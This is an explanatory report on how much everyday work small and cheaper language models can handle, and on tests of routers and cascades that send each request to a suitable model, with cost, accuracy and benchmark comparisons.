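Oddly, GPT-5 won or tied against Qwen3-235B on 81.9% of the chats, fewer than GPT-OSS-120B, a smaller model from the same company. Perhaps a stronger model couldn't give better answers to most of these prompts, or perhaps the judge couldn't tell that its answers were better. The judge did rate some models much lower, with Qwen3-14B winning or tying on only 48.9%. So even on chat, only some small models could do the work.

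### A simulated router

Saad-Falcon and colleagues also simulated a day's traffic of 80.2 million questions, divided between four small models on Apple desktops and Qwen3-235B in a data centre. A perfect router would send 80.7% of the questions to the small models and cut costs by 73.8% compared with using the large model for everything. The savings fell roughly in proportion to the router's accuracy, to 59.0% for a router that was right 80% of the time and 44.5% for one that was right 60% of the time.

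The percentages match because the simulation sends every question the router misjudges to the large model, at the large model's price. This makes every error over-routing, so a router that is wrong a fifth of the time loses a fifth of the saving and no quality.

A real router also sends some hard questions to small models. If it misjudged hard questions as often as easy ones, a fifth of the 19.3% that the small models couldn't answer would go to them anyway, producing about 3.1 million wrong answers in one day. The researchers advise companies to stop improving a router at around 80% accuracy and add more small models instead. That advice is sound if the router's only mistake is sending easy questions to large models, but otherwise it could lead to many wrong answers.

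The simulated saving is also relative to a cheap large model, Qwen3-235B, which cost $0.88 per million output tokens in August 2025. A company now paying frontier prices could save a larger share on each question it moves to a smaller model, but it would also be replacing a stronger model.

### What single questions leave out

The researchers dropped chat prompts that were malformed, not in English, or longer than 32,000 characters (roughly 8,000 tokens). A contract or a year of correspondence with a supplier can easily be longer than that, and a real inbox contains plenty of malformed messages, so the test may overstate how much everyday work small models can do. The researchers also removed duplicates, which probably has the opposite effect, because repeated questions are often the easiest to hand to a small model.

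An average score also doesn't show how reliably a model does any one task. A model that scores 71% might always succeed on 71% of the questions, or it might have a 71% chance on each. Only in the first case can a router separate the questions the model will get right from those it won't. Unreliability matters more in jobs with many steps. If a model is right 95% of the time on each step of a 20-step job and nobody checks its work, it will finish the job without a mistake only 36% of the time.

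The score also gives every question equal weight, so a dull poem and a wrong drug dose each count as one failure. GPT-OSS-120B had some of its weakest results in fields where a mistake can do serious harm. Across the chats and the two exam sets, it averaged 64.1% in legal services and 61.8% in healthcare support, compared with 85.6% in computing and mathematics.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues also ran a small test of longer work, which they call a sanity check. It used 165 assistant tasks from a benchmark called GAIA and 80 tasks from TerminalBench, in which a model types commands into a computer. They ran several models on both an Apple desktop and a data-centre machine, and scores were about two points lower on the desktop. GPT-OSS-120B completed only 28.2% of the terminal tasks there. The test compared hardware and included no leading closed models, so it doesn't show whether small models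 keep up with frontier models on long tasks.

### The case for small models in agents

An agent is a system in which a language model does a job by calling tools and other software. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper from NVIDIA, argues that agents are the best use for small models. The paper counts a model as small if it can run on a common consumer device fast enough to serve one user. In 2025, most models under 10 billion parameters met that definition.

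NVIDIA's researchers argue that an agent uses little of a large model's ability, because carefully written prompts confine a general-purpose model to a few repeated tasks, such as choosing a tool, filling in its settings or turning a document into a fixed format. They think a small model trained for one such task would do it well enough. It might do better, because other software has to read the output, and a model trained on a single format is less likely to reply in another.

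"Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI" claims that a 7-billion-parameter model costs 10 to 30 times less to serve than one with 70 to 175 billion. Retraining the smaller model takes a few hours of computing, so a company can fix a fault overnight. The company can also get training data from its own agents by logging their calls to the large model, removing private information and grouping similar calls. It then trains a small model on each group, using 10,000 to 100,000 examples, and switches to the small models one task at a time. It keeps a large model for open-ended reasoning and conversation.

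The researchers answer several objections, including that a large model will always understand language better than a small one of the same generation, however narrow the task. They reply that small models can have designs suited to their size, can be trained further on the task, and are cheap enough to run that they can reason for longer. They add that agents break hard problems into pieces so simple that broad understanding hardly matters.

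Breaking a hard problem into parts for small models works only if a person or a model breaks it up correctly, which can be the hardest part of the work. The paper allows for a large model in that role. Its examples of small models catching up also mix two kinds of comparison. Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, matched 30-billion-parameter models on common-sense reasoning and code, but SmolLM2 matched 70-billion-parameter models from two years earlier. The second kind shows that small models improve quickly, but large ones could still be staying ahead.

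The other serious objection is that large shared models are cheaper to run because a provider can keep its machines busy, while a specialised model may sit idle and needs staff to maintain it. The researchers concede that "the jury is still out" on this, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that small models are necessarily more economical. The Stanford measurements support the objection. An NVIDIA data-centre chip delivered 1.6 to 2.3 times as much accuracy per unit of energy as an Apple desktop when both ran the same models one question at a time. Handling 64 questions together raised the chip's efficiency by a further 11 to 20 times. But this is a reason not to run small models on one's own machines, since a company that buys a small model by the token already benefits from the provider's scale.

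Specialised training can bring a small model close to, or above, the performance of a much larger one. *ZeroHero* (Sorokin, Volovikova and colleagues, 2026) trained a separate agent from scratch for each of three simulated tasks, all with under 50 million parameters. Each agent first learned to imitate a much larger model's successful attempts at the task, then practised and learned from the results. In WebShop, a shopping simulation, a 10-million-parameter agent reached a 67.2% success rate, against 70% for its 7-billion-parameter teacher. In the game Crafter, a 5-million-parameter agent averaged 14.3 achievements, against 12 for its 27-billion-parameter teacher.

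These successes are narrow, since the shop had 1,000 products and no agent could do another agent's task. They also took a lot of examples. In a household simulation, the 10-million-parameter agent completed 5.2% of tasks after learning from the smallest set of demonstrations and 67.2% after the largest, which contained 63,379 recorded decisions. A company could collect that many for one high-volume chore, but probably not for forty different low-volume ones.

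In *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems*, Sharma and Mehta (2025) recommend small models as the default for agents but still prefer large ones for complex code repair, knowledge that a search can't supply, and safety-critical judgement in unfamiliar conditions. One table in their survey shows a small model cutting the cost per successful task to about a tenth. The table isn't evidence of that saving, because its values are illustrative and they tell readers to substitute their own measurements.

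### Where the tiers separate

Newer tests use longer jobs, and their results depend heavily on the test. Amazon (2026) published a large comparison on 1 December when it released Ergo, its open-weight model for coding and agents. The table shows some of the scores, all out of 100. GPT-5.5 belongs to the previous generation of frontier models, and Nemotron 3 Ultra is an open-weight model from NVIDIA.

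| Test | Nemotron 3 Ultra | GPT-5.5 | Ergo | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA 1.0 (professional tasks) | 78.7 | 83.3 | 86.2 | 90.8 | 84.4 |
| AutomationBench-AA (professional work) | 3.0 | 47.3 | 70.0 | 69.5 | 76.4 |
| DeepSWE (public coding test) | 3.7 | 69.2 | 74.2 | 71.3 | 75.2 |
| AI SWE (Amazon's private coding test) | 4.1 | 55.3 | 65.4 | 85.3 | 78.7 |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 (research tasks) | 0.2 | 6.3 | 21.3 | 61.2 | 70.2 |
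| Ultra Long Horizon (Amazon's private test of very long coding jobs) | 0.0 | 7.3 | 20.5 | 60.1 | 72.6 |

On GDPval-AA, a version of OpenAI's GDPval test of professional tasks, all thirteen models in the full comparison scored between 78.7 and 90.8. This version of the test probably can't distinguish strong models any more, since Fable 5.2 scored lower than six open-weight models, and a model that almost completely failed the coding and automation tests came within six points of it. The high scores are therefore weak evidence that nearly any model can now do professional work.

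Opus 5.5 does score higher than Ergo on AA-Briefcase, the office test scored by head-to-head comparisons. On the version Amazon reports, Opus has 1,797 points and Ergo has 1,615. On the usual scale for such ratings, that gap means Opus would win about 74% of direct comparisons.

The gap between Ergo and the frontier also grows with the length of the job. Ergo beat Opus 5.5 on DeepSWE, trailed it by 20 points on AI SWE and solved only a third as many of the very long jobs. Amazon drew its private tests from its own businesses, kept the data out of training and considers these tests the most objective measure. Its report of a 20-point deficit is believable because it had an incentive to choose tests on which Ergo does well.

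Ergo's advantage is price. It averaged $1.41 and 14.3 minutes per task on AI SWE. The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reports Amazon's claim that Ergo cost a tenth as much as Opus 5.5 there and was about 3.5 times as fast, which implies roughly $14 per task for Opus. The cost per success is then about $2.16 for Ergo and $16.50 for Opus.

Which model is cheaper also depends on the cost of failures. Opus costs about $12.70 more per task and fails 19.9 percentage points less often, so the two break even when a failed task costs about $64. An hour of an engineer's time spent finding out that a code change is wrong will often cost more than that.

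A cascade might do better than either. If a check caught every failure, a company could try Ergo first and pass the failures to Opus, at an average cost of about $6.30. The cascade would solve at least as many tasks as Opus alone, for less than half the price. This estimate is probably low, because it assumes that the tasks Ergo fails cost no more than average to run on Opus. It also assumes a perfect check, which companies seldom have for new work.

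Ergo is cheap but not small, with 1.1 trillion parameters according to EconoTimes' *Amazon’s Ergo Tops U.S. Open-Weight Agent Rankings at 1,108* (2026). Its result is therefore evidence about routing work between expensive and cheaper models, but it provides little evidence about models that run on a laptop.

Pass rates also miss differences that matter to a particular user. In *Amazon Ergo 1.0 for Agents*, Bien describes using Opus and Ergo to run the same agent, which turns a podcast transcript into a title, a summary and checked links. Both models picked the same title and found the same five people. Opus produced 32 verified links and Ergo produced 20. Opus also asked whether to leave a personal topic the guest had raised out of the summary, while Ergo included it without asking. The run cost $1.04 with Opus and between $0.21 and $0.35 with Ergo. For this job, Bien preferred to pay for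 Opus. This was a single run, but it shows that a task that looks routine can require a decision the instructions don't cover.

The lowest commercial tier is further behind. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine tests, using harder tests and more private ones. The scores and costs below, with every model at its "max" effort setting, show how uneven the steps between models are.

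| Model | Index score | Cost per task | Terminal-Bench-Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | $10.04 | 59% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57 | $6.24 | 63% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 55 | $1.27 | 58% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 36 | not given | 20% |

Sol comes within three points of Opus at about an eighth of the cost. Sonnet 5.5 came first on AA-Briefcase and scored 42% on FrontierCode, against 46% for Opus. Within these upper tiers, a company could move a lot of demanding work down a tier and lose little. Haiku, the lowest tier, solved a third as many of the science tasks as Opus, so moving work down to Haiku brings the largest price cut in Anthropic's range but also a large loss of ability on hard work.

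Effort settings complicate any ranking of models by tier. Opus 5.5 at low effort scored 35 and cost $0.98 a task, and Haiku at maximum effort scored about the same. A company that compares a large model on its lowest setting with a small one on its highest may find no surplus.

The new tests also widened the gap between open-weight models and the leader from 3 points to 12. The surplus a benchmark seems to reveal therefore depends partly on how hard its makers made it. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) made the hardest of these tests, *GDPx*. Its tasks come from fields such as chip design, quantitative trading and biology, and the best model scores 12%. They left out government, real estate and insurance because they expect AI's first trillion dollars of revenue to come from industries that can profit from frontier models. *GDPx* is therefore a poor guide to how well models handle an insurer's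 everyday email, just as a set of chatbot prompts is a poor guide to how well they design chips.

### Why "routine" moves

Smaller models have improved fast. Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested the best local model of each year on the same mix of questions, and the success rate rose from 23.2% for 2023 to 48.7% for 2024 and 71.3% for 2025. Accuracy divided by the power the computer draws, the "intelligence per watt" of their title, rose 5.3-fold over the two years. Better models contributed a factor of 3.1 and better hardware a factor of 1.7.

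The comparison uses the same questions throughout, so it shows small models reaching a standard set in 2025, but not that they were catching up with each year's frontier. Part of the gain also comes from counting larger models as "local". The 2024 model had 8 billion parameters in total and the 2025 model had 120 billion, which fit on a desktop only because desktops now come with far more memory. Progress on reasoning was uneven. Success on the hardest group of questions rose only from 3.3% to 4.7%, though the researchers had put questions in that group because current models couldn't solve them.

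*When will language models be good enough?* (Raffel, 2026) cites an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, or falls eightfold in two years. Prices may not fall as fast, but tasks do move to cheaper tiers of models. For example, Ergo scored 65.4% on AI SWE, beating two frontier models of the previous generation, GPT-5.5 (55.3%) and Opus 4.8 (40.8%).

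The same happens within one company's range of models. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026 at a price 60% below that of Fable 5.1, which was only a few weeks old (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states that Opus 5.5 matches or exceeds Fable 5.1 on many evaluations. A company that built a router in early September to reserve the hardest work for Fable 5.1 would have been paying extra by the end of the month for no clear benefit.

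Raffel suspects that models are already good enough for many purposes, and compares them to airliners, which stopped getting faster once extra speed was no longer worth the price. In one of the essay's examples, the programmer Simon Willison asked Fable to fix a small fault in a web page, and Fable built a system for running the program and taking screenshots before making a two-line change. Raffel thinks a weaker model with the right tools would have done the job better.

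That argument works for tasks that stay the same. But people who find that a model can do a day's work may start giving it tasks of that size, and then requests get harder while the small models improve. The evidence for this shift is thinner than the evidence that small models are catching up. WildChat can't be used to test for it, because its prompts come from 2024 or earlier, when few people would have thought to ask a chatbot to rebuild a payroll system.

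Small models' share of the work could fall even as they improve. Suppose a firm gives AI 100 short tasks a day, and a small model can do 70 of them. A year later, a better small model can do 90 of them, but staff have added 50 long jobs a day, and it can do only five of those. Its share of tasks has fallen from 70% to 63% (95 of 150). If each long job uses 50 times as many tokens as a short task, the small model's share of the tokens is only 13%.

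## Tests of systems that choose a model for each request

A small model that can do most of the work saves money only if a company can tell which requests to give it. Saad-Falcon and colleagues simulated a router that was right 80% of the time, but they assumed that accuracy and didn't measure it. Since 2023, researchers have built real routers and cascades and tested them on questions with known answers. The best ones save money, but much less than the early papers reported. In a test from October 2026, none of six commercial routers did better than choosing between two good models at random.

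### How the main designs decide

A fixed rule sends each type of task to one model. This is easiest when a company's own software makes the request, because a program that extracts invoice totals sends only one type of request. When people type their own requests, the system has to classify each message before it can apply the rule. vLLM Semantic Router, an off-the-shelf system, works this way. But every category mixes easy and hard requests, so a rule that sends all mathematics to the strong, expensive model uses it even for two-digit addition.

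In 2024, Ding, Mallick and colleagues published Hybrid LLM, an early router that uses a trained predictor to judge each request. It reads the question and estimates how much worse the small model's answer would be than the large model's. If the estimated gap is below a threshold, the small model answers. Raising the threshold saves more money but risks more bad answers. They reported up to 40% fewer calls to the large model with no drop in quality.

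RouteLLM, which Ong and colleagues released the same year, was trained on human preferences, including votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people pick the better of two models' answers to the same prompt. One version represents each request and each model as a list of numbers and combines the lists to estimate how likely the strong model's answer is to win. By default, the strong model gets the request if that chance exceeds 50%. Ong and colleagues reported that RouteLLM cut costs by more than half in some cases without loss of quality. Votes can reflect an answer's usefulness as well as its correctness, but voters can miss mistakes.

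Avengers-Pro (2025) chooses a model for each request without training a neural network of its own. It uses an existing model to turn each past question into a list of numbers, so that questions with similar meanings get similar lists, and sorts the questions into 64 groups. For each group, it records how well every model did and what it cost. When a new request arrives, the system finds the matching group and uses the model with the best record there. A setting between 0 and 1 controls how much quality counts against cost.

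FrugalGPT, a cascade that Chen, Zaharia and Zou published in 2023, uses a small scoring model to estimate how reliable each answer is and accepts or rejects the answer on that basis. The researchers reported matching GPT-4 at up to 98% lower cost. The saving depends on the system accepting enough of the cheaper models' answers.

Predictors and groups need records of how several models handled the same requests. A live router usually calls one model per request, so the company never learns what the others would have answered. Statisticians call this a contextual bandit problem, after the gambler who learns about a slot machine only by playing it. Tsai and Tran (2026), in *Reward-Based Online LLM Routing via NeuralUCB*, trained a router under this restriction. The router estimates the value of using each model on a request, defined as

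quality × e^(−λ × cost)

where λ sets how heavily cost counts. It adds a bonus for uncertainty, so it sometimes tries a model that it has seldom used on similar requests and learns from the result. A second component switches the bonus off when trying something new looks unhelpful.

Tsai and Tran replayed 36,497 stored questions with 11 models and revealed only the chosen model's result each time. Their router cost about a third as much as always taking the highest-quality option, though its answers were noticeably worse. Its average reward on the formula above was about 0.60, compared with about 0.52 for always using the cheapest model. RouteLLM scored only about 0.35, but in this test it chose between the best-value and worst-value models, a poor pairing for any two-model router.

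The replay also had a quality score for every answer. A company that routes live support messages may get a complaint, a thumbs-up or no feedback, and an experimental choice that goes wrong affects real customers. Learning from live feedback therefore suits tasks with a quick and reliable signal, such as writing code that can be checked with tests.

### Ten routers on the same questions

Each early team chose its own models, questions and prices, so nobody could compare their savings. In *LLMRouterBench*, published in January 2026, Li, Zhang and colleagues collected answers from 33 models on 21 datasets and tested ten routers on them. Nine were published methods and the tenth was the automatic router sold by OpenRouter, a company that gives customers access to many providers' models. The researchers trained the trainable routers on 70% of the questions, tested them on the other 30%, and averaged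 the results over five random splits.

One paper reports two tests of routing. The performance test measured whether routing among 20 small models of similar size could raise accuracy on 15 datasets. The cost test used 13 larger models, from cheap to expensive, on 10 datasets. GPT-5 was the best single model in the cost test, with an average score of 65.96%. The best router could match GPT-5 at 31.7% lower cost or, at a more expensive setting, beat its score by about 4% (2.6 percentage points). Several routers neither matched GPT-5 at a lower cost nor beat its score.

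The table shows some of the cost results. The last column gives the score that a random mixture of GPT-5 and Qwen3-235B would get at the same cost, calculated from the first two rows. The paper labels its costs as dollars per million tokens, but they add up to its total bill, so the table gives them as dollars for the roughly 3,700 test questions.

| System | Average score (%) | Cost | Random mixture at that cost (%) |
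|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 66.0 | $125.60 | – |
| Qwen3-235B alone | 55.7 | $6.93 | – |
| Hybrid LLM | 57.6 | $18.65 | 56.7 |
| FrugalGPT | 59.7 | $59.15 | 60.2 |
| RouteLLM | 67.7 | $111.26 | 64.7 |
| Avengers-Pro, quality weight 0.35 | 60.4 | $14.44 | 56.4 |
| Avengers-Pro, quality weight 0.65 | 66.2 | $87.34 | 62.7 |
| Avengers-Pro, quality weight 0.95 | 68.6 | $123.62 | 65.8 |

Hybrid LLM cut costs by 85% but scored 8.4 points lower than GPT-5, and FrugalGPT cut them by 53% but scored 6.3 points lower. Both did about as well as the random mixture. RouteLLM scored higher than GPT-5 and cost 11% less. The original claims were best cases on older models and different questions, so these results don't refute them. Li and colleagues ran RouteLLM and FrugalGPT at their default thresholds, and other settings would have produced different trade-offs. Still, a company shouldn't budget for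 a 98% saving, or even a 50% one, at equal quality.

Nearly all of RouteLLM's saving came from one of the ten datasets, a set of short factual questions called SimpleQA. It spent $2.26 there, where GPT-5 alone would have cost about $17. Qwen3-235B happened to be both better and much cheaper than GPT-5 on that set. On four of the other nine datasets, RouteLLM spent exactly as much as GPT-5 alone, so it was presumably sending every question to GPT-5.

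RouteLLM's lead in accuracy is also doubtful. About two thirds of it came from ArenaHard, a set of open-ended prompts marked by a model. GraphRouter, another of the ten, scored 85.1% on ArenaHard at its cheapest setting. Qwen3-235B scored 74.2% at exactly the same cost, though the two were probably giving the same answers. Some routers therefore seem to have received more generous marks on this set. Without ArenaHard, RouteLLM's lead over GPT-5 shrinks from 1.7 points to about 0.7.

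Avengers-Pro's scores on ArenaHard don't show the same problem, but 1.9 points of its 2.6-point lead over GPT-5 came from SWE-Bench, the set of real software bugs. GPT-5 solved 16.7% of them in this test, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each solved about 35%. Someone who knew the results could have written a rule sending every bug to Claude. Choosing the best model for each dataset in hindsight would have scored 69.2%, slightly more than any of the routers.

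On this evidence, the routers mainly learned which kinds of question suit which model, and a good fixed rule might have done as well. Recognising the kind of question was also easier than it would be at a company, because the training and test questions came from the same ten sets. The performance test supports the same conclusion about the routers. The four leading routers scored between 70.3% and 71.9%, compared with 68.0% for the best single model and 73.1% for using the best model for each dataset. Replacing the component that reads the questions with a far smaller one made little difference.

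Five of the people behind LLMRouterBench also worked on Avengers-Pro, the most successful router in the benchmark. They published their code and data, so others can check the result, but a test by outsiders would be stronger evidence.

### The questions that routers miss

An ideal router that chose a model with the right answer whenever there was one would have scored 91.6% in the performance test, about 20 points more than the best real router. On 11.9% of the queries, at most three of the 20 models were right. Avengers, the version of Avengers-Pro that ignores cost, answered 24.6% of these correctly, and EmbedLLM, another leading router, answered 23.2%. Li and colleagues see this as the main opportunity for improvement.

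Some of that gap must be luck, as with the panel of small models in *Intelligence per Watt*. On EmoryNLP, a dataset for recognising emotions in dialogue, no model scored above 40%, but at least one of the 20 was right on 76.5% of the questions. A router can't predict from the question which model will make a lucky guess. Nobody knows how much of the 20-point gap a better router could close, but running each question several times would show this.

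OpenRouter's automatic router scored 24.7% below GPT-5. It had a different pool of models, which customers couldn't change, so this wasn't a strict comparison of routing methods. But its pool was larger and included both GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. On the nine datasets that the router completed, it scored 49.7% for $82, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 60.4% for $48. A customer would have got better answers for less money by using DeepSeek-R1 for everything. These results apply to the router as it was in late 2025.

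Li and colleagues left out of the cost test any datasets on which most models already got nearly everything right, because such questions can't distinguish strong models from each other. But a cheap model is good enough for those requests, and routing them saves the most money. The test therefore measures routing on hard questions, such as those in Humanity's Last Exam, on which GPT-5 scored 26.6%. Routing simple requests, such as customer questions about parcels, should save more than the 31.7% measured in the test.

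The benchmark can't show how much more, or whether an inbox like that needs a router, since a company whose requests are nearly all easy can send everything to the cheap model. Routers are most useful when traffic mixes easy and hard requests that can be told apart from the question.

### Commercial routers against random choice

*Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (Wang, White and colleagues, 2026) tested six commercial routers in 14 settings in the summer of 2026, including products from OpenRouter, Microsoft Azure and Not Diamond. The test used 800 questions in eight categories, such as coding, office work and tool use. For each router, the paper also calculated the score that a random choice between Gemini 3.7 Flash and Opus 5 at high effort would get at the same average cost.

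No router beat the random choice. vLLM Semantic Router came closest, trailing by 1.0 point, which was within the margin of error, and a router from Orca trailed by the most, 10.5 points. vLLM's router had an advantage because Wang and colleagues had fitted it to their own training questions. OpenRouter's six settings were between 2.0 and 8.8 points behind. Restricting the random choice to models each router could use didn't change the conclusion.

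Much of the problem is the list of models the routers choose from. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored only 1.6 points lower than Opus 5 and cost 96% less, so few other models were better value at any price. Many of the routers spread requests across models that cost more than Flash and scored lower. Wang and colleagues also calculated how well a router could do if it knew exactly how hard each question was. With two well-chosen models, it always came within one point of the best result with any number of models. Bouchard found much the same for cascades.

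The routers also paid little attention to difficulty. Wang and colleagues trace this to the usual goal of maximising accuracy for a given budget. In the statistical model they use, a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty d correctly with probability σ(θ − d), where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. Using a strong model instead of a weak one therefore improves the chance of a right answer by

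σ(θ strong − d) − σ(θ weak − d)

which is largest when the difficulty is halfway between the two abilities. With abilities of 3 and 1, the gain is 46 points at a difficulty of 2, but only 4 points at a difficulty of −2, where both models nearly always succeed, or 6, where both nearly always fail. In their data, upgrading the questions between the 60th and 80th percentiles of difficulty gave 6.3 points more accuracy than upgrading the hardest fifth.

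Wang and colleagues regard this as a flaw in the goal. They argue that users would want the stronger model to try the hardest questions, even if it fails, and they propose scoring routers on how often they send hard questions to it. They accept that this is a judgement and that others may leave it out. Under the rule that Dekoninck and colleagues proved optimal, a question that neither model can answer should stay with the cheap one. The disagreement is about whether a strong model's failures are less harmful than a weak one's, which a pass-or-fail score can't show. They might be, perhaps because a strong model is more likely to get part of the job right or admit that it doesn't know.

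Wang and colleagues raise a similar objection about length. Short answers cost less, so a router can gain accuracy cheaply by sending questions with short answers to the expensive model. Doing this for the fifth of questions with the shortest answers reached an accuracy only 1.6 points below doing it for the hardest fifth, at 1.5% of the price. They call this "accuracy hacking", but it is sensible for a company that values every right answer equally. The score is misleading only when longer jobs are worth more, which is probably common, since a contract review matters more than a yes-or-no question.

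The researchers, who work at Fastino Labs, built their own two-model router, which does respond to the difficulty of a request. It was no more accurate than random choice either. They conclude that a router can add little when the two models are well chosen. The finding is more believable because it counts against their own router.

Each question was a single message from a benchmark, and each model answered it once. On the long coding jobs in Amazon's comparison, the gaps between models were many times larger than 1.6 points, so there is more to gain from sending each job to the right model. But it may also be harder to predict from the opening request which long jobs a cheap model will fail.

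### When the ranking depends on the weight given to cost

No single router is best, even among those that work. *LLMRouter* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, August 2026) compared more than 16 routers on 4,767 questions covering text, long conversations, images, video and time-series data. The routers chose among 18 open-weight models, the largest with 671 billion parameters. Most were scored at five settings, from counting only quality to giving cost four times the weight of quality.

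The routers' ranking changed considerably with the weight given to cost. On general text questions, a router called RouterDC came first when only quality counted and tenth of eleven when cost counted most. MLPRouter, a simple neural network, was near the bottom on image and video questions when only quality counted but ranked first when cost had 40% of the weight. A company that picks a router from a leaderboard based on accuracy could therefore choose one of the worst for its purpose. Some of the changes in rank may be due to chance, since the video set had only 27 questions and one of the image sets had 61.

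Feng and colleagues also report that learned routers beat the strongest fixed model by 14.6%. This is the relative gain of RouterDC, which scored 80.56% on general text, over always using the largest model, which scored 70.29%. But they tested only two fixed choices, the largest model and the smallest, and the largest isn't necessarily the best, since it was mediocre in several of their tests. The 14.6% doesn't show that routers beat the best single model, which is the comparison a buyer needs.

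RouterArena, an open leaderboard with about 8,400 questions, scores each router as a finished product, with whatever models that product uses. A high rank may therefore reflect a good list of models more than good choices among them. The scores are useful to customers buying a complete service, but Li and colleagues point out that they can't be used to tell which routing method is better.

R2-Router was first on RouterArena when its paper was accepted for a 2026 conference. Xue, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *R2-Router*, noticed that other routers treat a model as having one price and one quality for each question, though both depend on how long the answer is. Their router chooses a model and a length together. For every model, it predicts the quality at each of 16 limits, such as 50, 500 or 4,000 tokens, and picks the combination with the highest value of

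(1 − λ) × quality − λ × cost

It then sends the question with an instruction to use at most that many tokens. A strong model that would be too expensive for a full answer may still be the best choice for a short one.

To train their router, Xue and colleagues collected answers to 30,968 questions from 15 open-weight models at all 16 settings. Other routers cost four to five times as much to reach an average quality of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, and telling the models behind them to be concise didn't close the gap. In most of the tests, a model graded the answers, and its scores correlated at 0.82 with those of human experts. After training only on science and engineering questions, the router needed 26% of the best model's cost to match that model's quality in other subjects, while the next-best router needed 56%.

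These savings are larger than those in LLMRouterBench, but they are measured against other routers, on a mixture of questions that includes easier ones. A company can also get some of the benefit without routing, by asking a single strong model for shorter answers. Choosing the answer length is probably the more useful idea in the paper, since the system can still adjust the length when one model is clearly the best value.

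### Choosing a setting in advance

The 31.7% saving in LLMRouterBench is for the cheapest setting that matched GPT-5, but a company has to choose its setting before the traffic arrives. *SeLMRoute* (September 2026) chose its settings using only separate validation questions, then ran the final test. Its router was on average 2.66% more accurate than GPT-5, but the researchers concluded that the results didn't establish reliable savings.

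Hu, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Cheapest Feasible Router Fails*, measured how often a router that passes a company's tests later falls short of the service the company promised. They imagined a company that promises, for example, that at most 30% of its answers will be wrong and that it will answer at least 60% of requests. The company tests several routers on a sample and adopts the cheapest one that passes. In replays of stored benchmark results, at least one router passed in 91.82% of cases, but 32.22% of the adopted routers broke the promise on new questions. Those that failed missed the target by an average of 3.15 percentage points.

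The cause is a form of selection bias. Cheap routers tend to be close to the limit, where some pass the test by luck, and choosing the cheapest router that passed favours these. Picking a candidate on one sample and checking it on another helped only partly, as 21.08% of the adopted routers still failed.

Hu and colleagues found that a safety margin worked much better. They reduced failures to 1.78% by requiring a router to pass by ten points and allowing a slightly more expensive one if it passed by a wider margin. A suitable router was still available in 86.32% of cases. Their own method, which also accounts for uncertainty in each measurement, reduced failures to 0.73%. The safer routers cost more to run, so a company that wants dependable savings must accept smaller ones.

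The researchers used 19 groups of benchmark questions and replayed old answers, so the exact rates won't carry over to live use. They also assumed that new requests would be of the same kind as the sample. Real traffic changes over time, so the failure rate in a live service would probably be higher.

### Training costs and real traffic

Routers also cost money to build. Lai, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Routing Should Pay for Itself*, point out that training usually means running every candidate model on every sample question and marking all the answers. The number of requests needed to recover that expense is

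cost of the training data / saving per request

The records for LLMRouterBench's cost test took $2,772 to collect, including about $500 for marking, and the routers trained on 70% of them, or about $1,940 worth. GPT-5 cost about 3.4 cents per question, so a 31.7% saving is worth about 1.1 cents per question. The savings would cover the cost of the training data after roughly 180,000 requests, or five weeks at 5,000 requests a day. With a model that cost a tenth as much per question, the same percentage saving would take a year to cover it.

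Lai and colleagues found that much of this data is unnecessary. One existing router reached 99% of its full accuracy with 30% of the records, and another did so with 60%. Their own system, SaveRouter, groups similar questions and spends its budget on the models that look promising or uncertain for each group. It used 33% to 41% of the records on four benchmarks, and the fastest conventional router needed 1.9 to 9.5 times as many requests to recover its costs. Updating a router can also be cheap. Xue and colleagues put the cost of adding Gemini 3 Pro Preview to R2-Router at less than $50, with half an hour of training.

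Tests with real users are rare and mostly small. Feng and colleagues connected a set of models to the messaging service Slack and collected 234 judgements from 15 people comparing pairs of answers. A router that learned individual preferences predicted 83% of the held-out choices. Always picking the largest model matched 42% of those choices, and always picking the smallest matched 55%. The router that ranked first with simulated users ranked sixth with these real users. The sample is very small and the test didn't measure savings, but it suggests that people don't reliably prefer the bigger model's answers and that simulated users are a poor substitute for real ones.

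The best evidence from company traffic comes from *RouteNLP* (2026), a system for finance, customer service and legal work. An eight-week pilot handled about 5,000 queries a day, or some 280,000 in total, and cut costs by 58%, compared with the 62% predicted by the developers' benchmark. They estimate that only 25% to 35% of queries in these fields need a frontier model. If 30% of the spending stays at full price, the saving can't exceed 70%, so 58% is plausible and leaves room for errors and the cost of the cheap model.

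Routing accounts for only part of the result, because RouteNLP also retrains its small models on the kinds of request they handle badly, which steadily increases the share they can take. That may be why it saved more than the routers in LLMRouterBench, which had to use the models as they were. The pilot was also a single deployment, run by the people who built the system. Its results closely matched the benchmark's, which is encouraging for companies that can build a test from their own work but is little evidence of how an off-the-shelf router would perform.

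## Tests of splitting one long job between models

Routers like those Li and colleagues tested choose a model once, based on the opening request. In a fifty-step job, a system could choose a model at every step, and many steps, such as running a test or renaming a variable, look easy enough for a cheap model. But each model used needs a record of the earlier work as input, and on a long job the input usually costs more than the output.

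### Why agents reread so much

An AI agent works in a loop. The model receives the task, standing instructions and a list of tools, and replies with one action, such as opening a file. Ordinary software carries out the action and adds the result to the end of the conversation. A language model keeps no memory between calls, so the software resends the whole conversation at every step, and the model picks the next action.

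*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured the token use of eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 500 real software bugs, four times each. An average task used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a chatbot conversation about code, and about 3,500 times as many as a single coding puzzle. Input tokens made up most of the difference.

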